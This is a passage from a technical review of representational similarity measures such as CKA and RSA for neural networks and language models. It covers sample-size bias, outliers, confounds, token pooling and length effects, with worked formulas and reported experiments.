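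To measure this difference, the paper compares columns of the activation matrix instead of rows. Each unit becomes a point, placed according to its responses to all the inputs. Together these points form a cloud, called the encoding manifold, which may consist of separate clusters of specialized units or a continuous spread. The paper then compares the shapes of two such clouds using Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport theory.

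The experiment used small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, with 20 random seeds per condition. In one condition, an extra training loss pushed hidden units to specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 percent. CKA with the baseline networks was 0.976 in both conditions, while the similarity of the encoding manifolds fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The networks with specialized units also relied on more class-specific pathways, according to a gradient-based measure of each unit's contribution. Their mean accuracy on heavily blurred images was slightly lower, at 28.2 percent compared with 31.8 percent.

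The drop in manifold similarity is unsurprising because the extra loss was designed to produce clusters. The differences in pathways and blur robustness are more informative because the loss did not target them directly, though the effect on robustness is small. The paper also sampled units from recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex. RSA and CKA stayed close to their maximum with only 5 percent of the neurons, even when they were chosen at random, so a small part of a population can be enough to produce a high score.

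How much this objection counts against CKA depends on where the activations come from. Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units changes what the network can compute next. The residual stream has no such operation on its individual coordinates. Consistent with this, Yamins and Nayebi find that their matching of individual units holds for the MLP and attention branches of a transformer but not for the residual stream. CKA's invariance to rotation is therefore a smaller problem for layer maps of the residual stream than its weighting by variance.

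## Numerical tests of sample size, outliers and nuisance variation

A layer map depends on which inputs a researcher runs through the model and how many. Researchers can measure this dependence by changing the data or the activations in a known way and recomputing the score. The simplest test compares two matrices of independent noise, which should ideally score zero.

### Too few inputs

Fill $X$ and $Y$ with independent standard normal numbers, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns each. A diagonal entry of the Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ is a sum of $p$ squares and comes out close to $p$. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of $p$ products with random signs, so it averages zero and has variance $p$. The numerator of CKA multiplies $K$ and $L = YY^\top$ entry by entry. Its off-diagonal terms cancel on average, but the $n$ diagonal terms are all close to $p^2$, and they add up. Each squared norm in the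 denominator contains the same $np^2$ from the diagonal plus about $n^2p$ from the off-diagonal entries. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{n+p}.$$

Centering hardly changes this. With 4,096 features, two unrelated layers score 0.976 on 100 inputs and still score 0.29 on 10,000.

Real activations are less affected because their features are correlated. The same calculation for correlated features replaces $p$ with the participation ratio of the layer, $D = (\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance. $D$ is an effective number of dimensions, equal to $p$ if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. The table gives $D/(n+D)$, the score of two unrelated layers with the same $D$.

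| Effective dimensions | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

In trained networks, the number of effective dimensions $D$ is usually far smaller than the number of features, so a few thousand inputs often suffice. With only 100 prompts, the sample-size problem is serious and affects layers unevenly. Layers of one transformer all have the same width but can differ in $D$, so differences in $D$ may account for part of the contrast in a layer map.

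### The debiased estimator and the shuffled baseline

The whole excess comes from the diagonals, where each input's vector meets itself. The debiased estimator therefore sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and centers what is left with slightly different constants. For $i \neq j$,

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} K_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} K_{kl}.$$

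With these constants, every row still sums to zero even though its diagonal entry is missing. Debiased CKA is the cosine between $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. It can be negative, and for unrelated layers it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt2/n$, or 0.014 for 100 inputs.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, ran the noise test numerically. They compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA climbed as the columns multiplied, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. For unequal widths the expected score is

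$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{n+p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{n+p_2}},$$

which puts the climb in this experiment at 0.07 to 0.71. To get close to 1, both matrices must be much wider than the number of inputs.

Murphy and colleagues also tested CKA on brain recordings, where inputs are scarce. They compared fMRI responses from the visual areas of three people, who had viewed 720 object images, with the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. As a control, they shuffled the rows of the brain data so that each image was paired with the response to a different image. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly after shuffling, and it did not fall at all on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of responses to 1,854 images. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and random numbers in both cases, and positive only for the correctly paired fMRI data. It also reproduced a pattern from earlier work, in which early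 visual areas match lower network layers and later areas match higher ones. The values were small, and the MEG data showed no alignment, though the group suggests better preprocessing might change this.

Ordinary CKA gave different scores to shuffled brain data and to random numbers in a matrix of the same shape. The group hypothesises that CKA responds to a general pattern of neural activity that survives shuffling. A simpler explanation is that the two differ in participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, so real recordings have fewer effective dimensions than independent noise, and shuffling the rows doesn't change that number.

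Shuffling also works as a correction in its own right. A researcher permutes the rows of one matrix many times and compares the real score with the shuffled ones. The average over all permutations has a closed form,

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat D_X \hat D_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $\hat D_X$ and $\hat D_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two recorded matrices. It costs almost nothing to compute for every cell of a layer map. Actual shuffles are necessary only to find how widely the scores scatter.

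Murphy and colleagues report no bias left after the correction. Some can remain in theory, because the score divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and such a ratio can be biased. The correction also assumes that rows are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. Two layers of one model will easily score above a shuffled baseline because both respond to the same inputs. Such a result shows only that the layers share something, which could be sentence length or token position.

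### One class or one point far from the rest

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, changed the activations instead of the number of inputs. They copied a layer $X$, left a fraction $\rho$ of its rows in place and shifted all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. Distances within each group stay the same, and a linear classifier that separated the two groups can go on separating them if the shift points away from its boundary. As $c$ grows, however, linear CKA between the copy and the original tends to

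$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the rows that stayed. The reason is that the shift eventually swamps everything else in the copy's Gram matrix, which then records only the group each row belongs to. The limit measures how strongly the original layer separated the same two groups.

One test used 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved the second cube in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly dropped below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of 0.11 for large shifts. A shift of only 3.3 lowered the score to about 0.75, although two points in the same cube are typically 12.9 apart. That shift accounts for only 3 percent of the total variance, but this variance lies in one direction while the rest is spread over a thousand, and CKA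 weights directions by the square of their variance.

RBF CKA also dropped when its bandwidth was the median distance between points. It was unaffected at 0.2 times the median, where only close neighbours count. But in the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, that bandwidth gave fewer correct matches than wider ones.

The same thing happened with real activations. Davari and colleagues took a CNN's last hidden layer activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which a support vector machine separated by class with about 91 percent accuracy. They then shifted the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the class boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90 percent accuracy.

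A single outlier can also lower CKA if it is far enough away. If a layer has 25 effective dimensions and one of 10,000 inputs moves in a direction where the others vary little, CKA with the original layer falls to about 0.71 when the displacement reaches 45 times the typical vector length. As the displacement grows further, CKA approaches about 0.0005. With 100 inputs, a displacement of about five typical lengths is enough to cause the same drop to 0.71. In the CIFAR-10 test, a single image also had to move far to lower CKA.

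Debiasing helps against a lone outlier because the outlier's largest entry in the Gram matrix is on the diagonal. It helps much less against a group of inputs that move together, since their inner products with one another are off the diagonal.

### Layer maps made to order

In these tests Davari and colleagues edited activations by hand. They also tested whether a working network could have almost any layer map by further training a CNN, already trained on CIFAR-10, to reproduce its original outputs while bringing its layer map close to a target they had chosen. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with a separate run for each kernel.

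| Target for the layer map | Linear CKA | RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| First and last layer similar | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| All layers similar | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4 | 84.3 |

Other targets were pictures, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The network's maps came to resemble them closely, with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. The group examined the network whose layers all looked similar and found that training had pushed a set of images from a single class far from the rest. This is the subset shift from the theorem, although nobody had specified it as the solution.

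The internal geometry could change a great deal with little or no effect on the output, as in the simpler networks that Braun and colleagues studied. The experiment gives less reason to distrust maps of ordinary models, which were not trained to produce a particular map. Davari and colleagues also acknowledge that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications.

### Blocks produced by a few dominant examples

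Some layer maps contain large bright squares, where consecutive layers all have high CKA with one another. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith described this block structure in 2021 in very wide and very deep image classifiers. According to Davari and colleagues, the same three researchers traced the blocks in 2022 to a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics. A block alone may therefore not show that its layers do little or that the network has more capacity than it needs.

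A few outlier inputs can make two otherwise unrelated layers look similar under CKA. Suppose two layers are unrelated on 990 of 1,000 inputs, with 25 effective dimensions each. In both layers, the remaining ten inputs have vectors ten times the typical length, all pointing the same way. These ten add a component of norm about 1,000 to each Gram matrix, while the 990 contribute about 200. CKA between the layers is then about $1000^2/(1000^2 + 200^2) \approx 0.96$. Without the ten inputs it would be about 0.02, which is small-sample bias. If the ten inputs behave this way throughout a run of layers, the run appears as a block in the similarity matrix. Debiasing would not remove the block, because nine tenths of the overlap comes from pairs of different inputs.

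Davari and colleagues found that the blocks in wide networks' layer similarity maps can be removed with little loss of accuracy. They trained ResNet-34 networks two, four and five times the usual width to match the layer similarity map of the ordinary-width network. The structures typical of wide networks disappeared. Accuracy went from 93.9 to 93.3 percent at twice the usual width, from 93.7 to 94.1 percent at four times, and from 93.7 to 93.2 percent at five times.

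One check is to leave out the inputs with the longest vectors and redraw the map, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and the excluded inputs may be ones that need different processing. Deleting the largest principal component from each layer also works in the example above and keeps all the inputs, but it fails when that component holds the variable of interest. In the layer $(3a, b)$, where $a$ is the answer to the task and $b$ is a nuisance variable, it would delete $a$ and keep $b$.

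Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, propose to ignore large distances altogether. Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), keeps only the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input. It gives neighbour $j$ of input $i$ the weight

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x_i, x_j) - r_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d$ is distance, $r_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ is set so that the weights in each row add up to a fixed total. An outlier then has no more total weight than any other input. The two matrices of weights are centered by row and compared by their cosine, as in CKA.

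When Islam and colleagues repeated the test with two separated clouds of points, MKA stayed high as the distance grew, while RBF CKA fell. For ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, the blocks that appear with CKA were much fainter with MKA and vanished in the later layers. MKA also varied less than competing measures when the number of neighbours changed.

MKA does not capture how distant groups are arranged relative to one another, which may be what a researcher wants to compare. It also has no clear advantage for language models. On ReSi, a benchmark for similarity measures, MKA had the best ranks for image models, but CKA ranked higher on the language tasks, which used BERT and ALBERT.

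### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two layers can also look alike because both preserve similarities and differences already present among the inputs. Networks with random weights tend to keep nearby inputs close together, at least in their first layers. The Gram matrices of two such networks then both resemble the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, and so they resemble each other.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random networks by adding strong independent noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, CKA between the first layers of the two random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Small-sample bias may account for some of this, since they used ordinary CKA on only 20 images, but Davari and colleagues found a similar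 effect. They compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA between the early layers was high in both comparisons, even though the filters looked very different and linear probes showed that the features were not equally useful.

The simplest safeguard is to compute the same map for an untrained copy of the model on the same inputs and see what training has added. This roughly doubles the work, and the result depends on how the weights are randomized. Cui and colleagues tried both drawing fresh random weights and shuffling the trained ones, which preserves their distribution. The difference between two CKA values is also hard to interpret, especially since some untrained models score higher than trained ones.

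Cui and colleagues instead subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can explain. With $K_0$ for the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, they fit one coefficient by least squares and keep the residual:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}, \qquad dK = K - \hat\alpha K_0.$$

They do the same for $L$, drop the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction creates, rescale, and compute CKA on the results. Apart from the eigenvalue step, this is a partial correlation. If two layers have CKA $s_1$ and $s_2$ with the inputs and $s_{12}$ with each other, the corrected score for centered matrices is

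$$\frac{s_{12} - s_1 s_2}{\sqrt{(1-s_1^2)(1-s_2^2)}}.$$

If two layers each have a CKA of 0.9 with the inputs and 0.9 with each other, adjusting for the inputs lowers their CKA with each other to 0.47. If that CKA starts at 0.81, the adjusted value is zero, because 0.81 is the value expected from the inputs alone.

In the ResNet example, the correction reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. A larger test compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs in which one network had learned ImageNet and the other CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues counted how many trained pairs scored clearly above the random ones. Averaged over the blocks, the correction raised this share from 24 to 50 percent for CKA and from 2 to 25 percent for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, corrected CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified none. Beyond the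 fourth block neither version worked, perhaps because networks that learn different classes differ there.

The largest gain came with a language model. The group fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian versions of a sentence-similarity task. They expected the fine-tuned model to stay closest to the original for languages closest to English. With ordinary CKA, the rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was $-0.23$, so the order was partly backwards. The correction raised the correlation to 0.72, which is encouraging but rests on only four languages. However, the correction barely helped predict which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, raising the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

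The added computing time is negligible, about 0.4 seconds per layer for 3,000 sentences, but the method's assumptions are a bigger drawback. It assumes that input similarity adds linearly to the similarity within a layer, which becomes less plausible with depth. Text also has no natural raw Gram matrix, so users must first choose a numerical form for the inputs. If the answer to a task correlates with input similarity, subtracting that similarity also removes some of the information about the answer.

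Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the inputs'. This separated trained from random networks better in the deep blocks, but it discards what the layer carries over from earlier layers, which is most of the vector in a residual stream.

### The mimic effect and the modulation effect

Regression on the raw inputs cannot help when two layers use different properties of the inputs and those properties vary together. Suppose one layer encodes only grammatical number and another only tense, each as a single feature that is $+1$ or $-1$. On a balanced set of sentences, their CKA is 0. If 90 percent of the plural sentences are in the past tense and 90 percent of the singular ones are in the present, the correlation between the two features is 0.8 and CKA is 0.64. If every plural sentence is in the past tense and every singular one is in the present,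 CKA is 1, even though neither layer has changed.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated two problems with RSA. Systems that use different features can get a high similarity score, which they call a mimic effect, and the score depends on the choice of test inputs, which they call a modulation effect. CKA is open to the same problems.

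In their main experiment, they trained a VGG-16 image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and trained other copies on pictures with one added pixel whose position indicated the class. These copies classified marked pictures perfectly and performed near chance on unmarked ones, so they relied on the pixel alone. In one version, the experimenters chose the ten pixel positions so that classes the ordinary network represented as similar had nearby pixels. On marked pictures, the RSA score between this copy and the ordinary network was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the distances between pixel positions were unrelated to the distances between classes in the ordinary network, or ran opposite to them. On unmarked pictures, the score was low for all the copies.

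Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognizing objects. A network that used only a small marker patch matched the monkeys' neural responses as well as a network trained on natural images did.

A further experiment with human brain recordings partly addresses the objection that Dujmović and colleagues had tailored the pixel positions to the neural data, and that real confounds would rarely line up so well. In this experiment, the positions followed only the category tree of the stimuli, which separates animate from inanimate, humans from animals, and faces from bodies. The pixel-reading network still matched the human data as well as an ordinary network did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Colour, texture and shape could all follow such a tree in natural pictures. The experiments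 do not show that any of them produces the published similarities between networks and brains, and the researchers acknowledge that finding the actual confound would be difficult.

Researchers can balance the inputs or regress out a confound only if they know what it is and have inputs in which it varies separately. In natural images or text, an unnoticed confound may be present throughout the dataset. Repeating a comparison on a differently composed set of inputs is an easy but partial check. If the score changes sharply, it depends on the composition of the data, but a stable score could still reflect a confound that both sets contain.

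### Separating paraphrase from meaning

For language models, wording is a natural choice of nuisance variation. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, built 1,400 groups of sentences, each based on one starting sentence such as "What is the official language of France?". Each group contains 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning, some on the same topic (the currency of France) and some on another (the longest river in South America). They ran the sentences through nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters and recorded the vector at the final token.

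For each group, they computed the covariance $S_{\mathrm{sp}}$ of the changes that paraphrasing causes and the covariance $S_{\mathrm{sc}}$ of the changes that a new meaning causes. They then looked for directions $v$ with a large ratio

$$\frac{v^\top S_{\mathrm{sc}}\, v}{v^\top S_{\mathrm{sp}}\, v}.$$

Values along these directions change with meaning but relatively little with rewording. The method treats everything perpendicular to them as nuisance. To test this split, the researchers took the difference between the mean vectors of two groups of sentences and measured its nuisance energy, the fraction of its squared length that lies outside the selected directions. It was between 1 and 2.3 percent in all nine models, and 1.3 to 1.4 percent in Llama 3. Differences in meaning thus lie almost entirely in the selected directions.

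The share of a layer's total variance that comes from wording would matter for CKA, but this fraction does not measure it, because a direction can have a high ratio and very little variance. An indirect comparison suggests that variance is a poor guide to which directions are informative. Dasgupta and colleagues tried to identify which model had produced a set of activations, using either the selected directions or the same number of principal components. Accuracy over four model families was 95.5 percent with the selected directions and 86.1 percent with the principal components. Recognizing a model is a different task from recognizing a meaning, so the result does not show that the largest components contain mostly wording.

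A researcher could in principle project every layer onto the meaning-related directions and compute CKA on what remains. This requires labelled paraphrases and changes of meaning, and the ones in this study are synthetic. The directions are also specific to each group of sentences, whereas a layer map needs one projection for all its inputs. Finally, the projection would remove information in the supposed nuisance part that the model uses to predict the next token. When the group replaced the nuisance part of Llama 3's activations with that of a paraphrase, the next-token distribution shifted by a KL divergence of 0.138, compared with 0.040 when it replaced the meaning-related part in the same way.

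## Comparisons of ways to combine tokens and examples

Running 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each through a transformer gives 100,000 vectors per layer, and the researcher must choose which become rows of the activation matrix. Kornblith and colleagues gave every token its own row in their transformer test, while Dasgupta and colleagues kept only the final token of each sentence. This choice can reverse whether a similarity score rises or falls across layers.

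### From token vectors to rows

The table lists the usual choices. The CLS token is a marker that BERT and related models place at the start of every input.

| Choice | Rows | Variation it keeps | Variation it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | one per token | differences between texts, between tokens of one text and between positions | none, but long texts and frequent kinds of token count most |
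| Average over tokens | one per text | what the tokens of a text have in common, and traces of its length | most differences between tokens of one text |
| Last token or CLS token | one per text | whatever the model has gathered at that token | anything present only at other tokens |
| One fixed position | one per text | differences between texts at that position | all other positions, and the effect of position itself |
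| A score per text, averaged afterwards | none shared between texts | how far the layers agree within each text | which texts resemble each other |

Token position is a source of nuisance variation in most comparisons. If every token is a row and both layers encode position, the shared position signal raises CKA. If each row is the token at the same fixed position in a different text, position adds the same vector to every row, and centering removes it. Averaging the tokens in each text also lets centering remove the position signal when all texts have the same length, but if lengths differ, some of the signal remains as a difference between short and long texts.

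In a GPT-style model, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole text. The model uses that representation to predict the next word. The last token is therefore the natural choice for a comparison with the logit lens on that prediction.

One way to score each text separately is to take the cosine between its vectors in two layers, as in some work on early-exit models, which can stop at an intermediate layer. Another is to compute CKA between the layers for each text, with its tokens as rows.

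Using every token and averaging can give very different answers. Suppose each token vector is the sum of a part common to the whole text and a part specific to the token. Both parts are random, with equal variance in all directions, and the token part has nine times the variance of the text part. Averaging over 100 tokens leaves the text part unchanged and divides the variance of the token part by 100. If two layers have the same text parts but unrelated token parts, their CKA on unlimited data is

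$$\left(\frac{1}{1+9}\right)^2 = 0.01 \ \text{ with every token as a row}, \qquad \left(\frac{1}{1+0.09}\right)^2 \approx 0.84 \ \text{ after averaging}.$$

If they instead have the same token parts but unrelated text parts, the scores are 0.81 and 0.007. A researcher studying a text's topic would want the average, while one studying each word's grammatical role would want the tokens.

### Two layers that differ at one position in ten

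The two methods can also agree and both miss the relevant difference. Suppose every text has ten positions whose vectors are independent, with mean zero and covariance $I$. Two layers have identical vectors at the first nine positions and unrelated ones at the tenth, where the model's answer is read out. With unlimited texts, covariance matrices replace $Y^\top X$, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ in the formula for linear CKA.

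If every token is a row, each layer has covariance $I$. Nine tenths of the rows match between the layers, so the cross-covariance is $0.9\,I$ and CKA is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Averaging the ten positions divides the covariance and cross-covariance by ten, giving $0.1\,I$ and $0.09\,I$, so CKA is still 0.81. At the tenth position alone, the cross-covariance is zero, so CKA is also zero.

Computing CKA separately at each position and averaging the ten results gives 0.9. Computing debiased CKA within each text, with its ten tokens as rows, gives about 0.8. Ordinary CKA within each text would be close to 1 for layers with thousands of features, even if the layers disagreed everywhere, because small-sample bias inflates it.

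The score shows this difference even less in longer texts. If two layers disagree at only one of $T$ positions, the score is $(1-1/T)^2$, which is 0.98 for 100 tokens and 0.998 for 1,000. Yet if that position is the last one, a linear probe there could read the answer perfectly from one layer and not at all from the other.

Vector length also affects the scores. If the vectors at the tenth position are three times as long as the rest, the token-level and averaged scores both fall to 0.25. Tokens with very long vectors can therefore dominate a score, making it high or low depending on whether the layers agree at those tokens.

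### Tokens of one text are not independent rows

Using every token increases the sample size, since 100 texts of 100 tokens give 10,000 rows, but it can also inflate CKA. Tokens of the same text share a topic, an author and a context, and attention mixes information between them, so their vectors tend to have positive inner products in any layer. When two layers are compared, both Gram matrices therefore have raised values for the same pairs of rows, which increases CKA even if the layers are otherwise unrelated.

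Debiasing does not help, because these pairs lie off the diagonal. Suppose a fraction $f$ of each layer's variance is common to all tokens of a text, the layers have $D$ equally strong dimensions, and there are $S$ texts of equal length. For unrelated layers, debiased CKA is then roughly

$$\frac{f^2 D}{f^2 D + S}.$$

With $f = 0.5$, $D = 500$ and $S = 100$, the value is about 0.55 instead of zero. Adding tokens to each text leaves it almost unchanged, while adding texts lowers it. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the texts and gives a baseline near zero after debiasing. Shuffling whole texts, with the tokens of each kept in order, gives a baseline that includes the dependence between tokens in the same text.

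### The dispute over multilingual BERT

Pooling was one difference between two studies that disagreed about multilingual BERT (mBERT), a model trained on text in many languages. Both studies compared two activation matrices from the same layer, in which matching rows hold a sentence and its translation. In 2019, Singh and colleagues used the CLS token and PWCCA. They found that translations became less similar with depth and concluded that the model has no common representation for different languages. In 2021, Muller and colleagues used mean pooling and CKA and found that similarity rose from the early layers to the middle ones.

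Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, compared using the CLS token with averaging the tokens, applying PWCCA, SVCCA and CKA to the same data. They paired English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French, using 10,000 sentence pairs for each language. Similarity fell with depth only when they used the CLS token with PWCCA. Changing either the pooling or the measure made similarity rise with depth, although the trend was weaker for PWCCA on averaged tokens.

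They attribute the conflict mainly to the weakness of the CLS token. mBERT's training uses this token's vector only at the last layer, to predict whether one sentence follows another. Before the first block, this vector is the same for every sentence, so centering leaves nothing to compare. In the first five layers, the cosine between CLS vectors was close to 1 for both translations and random sentence pairs.

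Del and Fishel also ran a readout that doesn't depend on any of the three measures. For each English sentence, they looked for the closest vector among all 10,000 sentences in the other language and checked whether it belonged to the translation. With the CLS token, it almost never did in the first five layers. The CLS token did better in later layers, but mean pooling still found the translation about 30 percentage points more often.

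This is good evidence against using the CLS token in early layers. It is weaker evidence that averages capture meaning, because names and numbers that stay the same in translation also help identify a sentence. It also doesn't explain why PWCCA disagreed with CKA and SVCCA on the same CLS vectors. In a later paper, the pair attribute the conflict to pooling in one passage and to the similarity measure in another. Both explanations fit the results, because changing either the pooling or the measure was enough to reverse the trend.

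Del and Fishel's later paper, *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022), also contains a case in which mean pooling with CKA, the combination they had recommended, fails. They trained three versions of the multilingual model XLM-R that differed only in their normalization steps, then fine-tuned each on an English classification task and tested it in other languages. The version with the most normalization, called Normformer, reached 79 percent accuracy in English, 72 in French and 71 in Bulgarian, about the same as the other two. But its CKA between languages dropped to around zero in the middle of the network and stayed there, both before and after fine-tuning.

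The closest-sentence test still found more than half of the French translations in those layers, and PWCCA and SVCCA gave scores of 0.5 to 0.8. A second training run from a different starting point produced the same CKA result. The researchers suspect that CKA dropped because of its weighting by variance, its normalization, or both. A few strong directions that differ between languages would be enough to cause the drop. They propose instead correlating each feature with the same feature in the other language and averaging the correlations, a method that makes sense only within one model.

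### Mean-pooled cosine depends on length

Averaging makes vectors from long texts less noisy than those from short ones. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, work out what this does to cosine similarity. They start from a common observation about transformers, called anisotropy: the token vectors of a layer tend to point in roughly the same direction. In their model, each token vector is a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging over $n$ tokens preserves $\mu$ and divides the variance of the noise by $n$. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is about

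$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The cosine increases with the length of each text, whatever the texts contain. In the simulation with random vectors, $d = 4096$, $\|\mu\| = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, so $\rho$ is about 41. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens, 0.71 for two of 100 and 0.96 for two of 1,000.

To see how much this matters in practice, Mitra and Kumar used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had claimed that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. They measured Python proximity, which is how much closer a language is to Python than to the remaining languages, averaged over the middle layers. They then tried to predict it from the length ratio, which is the token count of the shortest solution divided by that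 of the longest.

The length ratio alone explained 72 percent of the variance in CodeLlama-7B ($R^2 = 0.72$), 75 percent in its Python version, 67 percent in CodeLlama-13B and 52 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of common tokens improved the prediction by a percentage point at most. For CodeLlama-7B, they repeated the analysis with two measures that do not average the tokens first:

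| Measure | Variance explained by all predictors | Standardized coefficient of the length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled cosine | 0.72 | +0.86 |
| RV coefficient | 0.30 | +0.51 |
| Linear CKA | 0.13 | −0.37 |

The sign reverses under CKA. For natural language, the length ratio explained 23 percent of the variance in mean-pooled cosine between English and French sentences in Mistral-7B, and 33 percent between English and German. With CKA, it explained less than 1 percent for both pairs. Mitra and Kumar conclude that claims about a privileged role for Python or English need to be re-examined, and they recommend measures such as CKA instead of mean-pooled cosine.

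The formula is sound within its assumptions, but it does not support everything the paper derives from it. Python solutions have the fewest tokens, and shorter texts give a lower cosine, so the length effect should make Python look less central than it is. The formula does predict the positive coefficient, because Python's disadvantage shrinks as its solutions approach the length of the others. Length could therefore explain differences between problems without making Python look like a hub.

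In a further test, on the image–text model CLIP, caption length explained 21 percent of the variance with CLIP's usual end-of-text token, but less than 1 percent after mean pooling. The researchers attribute this to weak anisotropy, which they say makes $\rho$ small. This explanation also has the direction wrong, because by their own definition a weak shared vector makes $\rho$ large. Length matters most when $\rho$ is about equal to the number of tokens. When $\rho$ is far smaller, the cosine is near 1 at every length, and when $\rho$ is far larger, it is near 0.

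### Can CKA values of 0.9997 be right?

Mitra and Kumar also report the CKA values themselves, as evidence that real convergence between languages remains after the effect of length is removed. The mean is 0.9997 for both language pairs in Mistral-7B. For code, it is 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B, 0.91 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.52 in the Python version of CodeLlama-7B. Three details of the method affect how to interpret these numbers.

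The first problem is the number of tokens. CKA needs matching rows, but a sentence and its translation do not match word for word. The researchers therefore kept only tokens with the same written form in both texts, such as names, numbers and punctuation. They required at least three such tokens per sentence pair but do not report the actual counts. With 4,096 features, three rows of pure noise give an expected CKA of about $4096/4099 = 0.9993$. Debiased CKA is undefined for three rows because its centering step sets every entry of the Gram matrix to zero.

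However, small-sample bias alone would produce a value slightly below 0.9997. With three rows, unrelated layers would need about 10,000 effective dimensions to reach 0.9997, which is more than the number of features in Mistral-7B. Real activations have far fewer effective dimensions, so something else must contribute.

Missing centering is a strong candidate. The paper prints the formula for CKA without a centering step and says that linear CKA changes when one adds a constant vector to all rows, which is true only of the uncentered version. Without centering, the shared vector $\mu$ appears in every entry of both Gram matrices and makes them look alike. Under the paper's own model of token vectors, two sets of unrelated tokens then have a score of about

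$$\frac{1}{1 + (2\rho + \rho^2)/d}$$

when there are many tokens, and a higher one when there are few. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $d = 4096$, this is 0.9997.

The RV coefficient and linear CKA are the same quantity when computed on the same rows of centered data, so their length coefficients would have the same sign. Because the signs are opposite here, the two scores must differ in their rows, centering or formula.

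A third possibility is that the shared tokens include a marker at the start of every text, and that its vector is very long. This one row would then dominate both Gram matrices and push even centered CKA towards 1. The next study shows that Mistral-7B has some extremely large activations.

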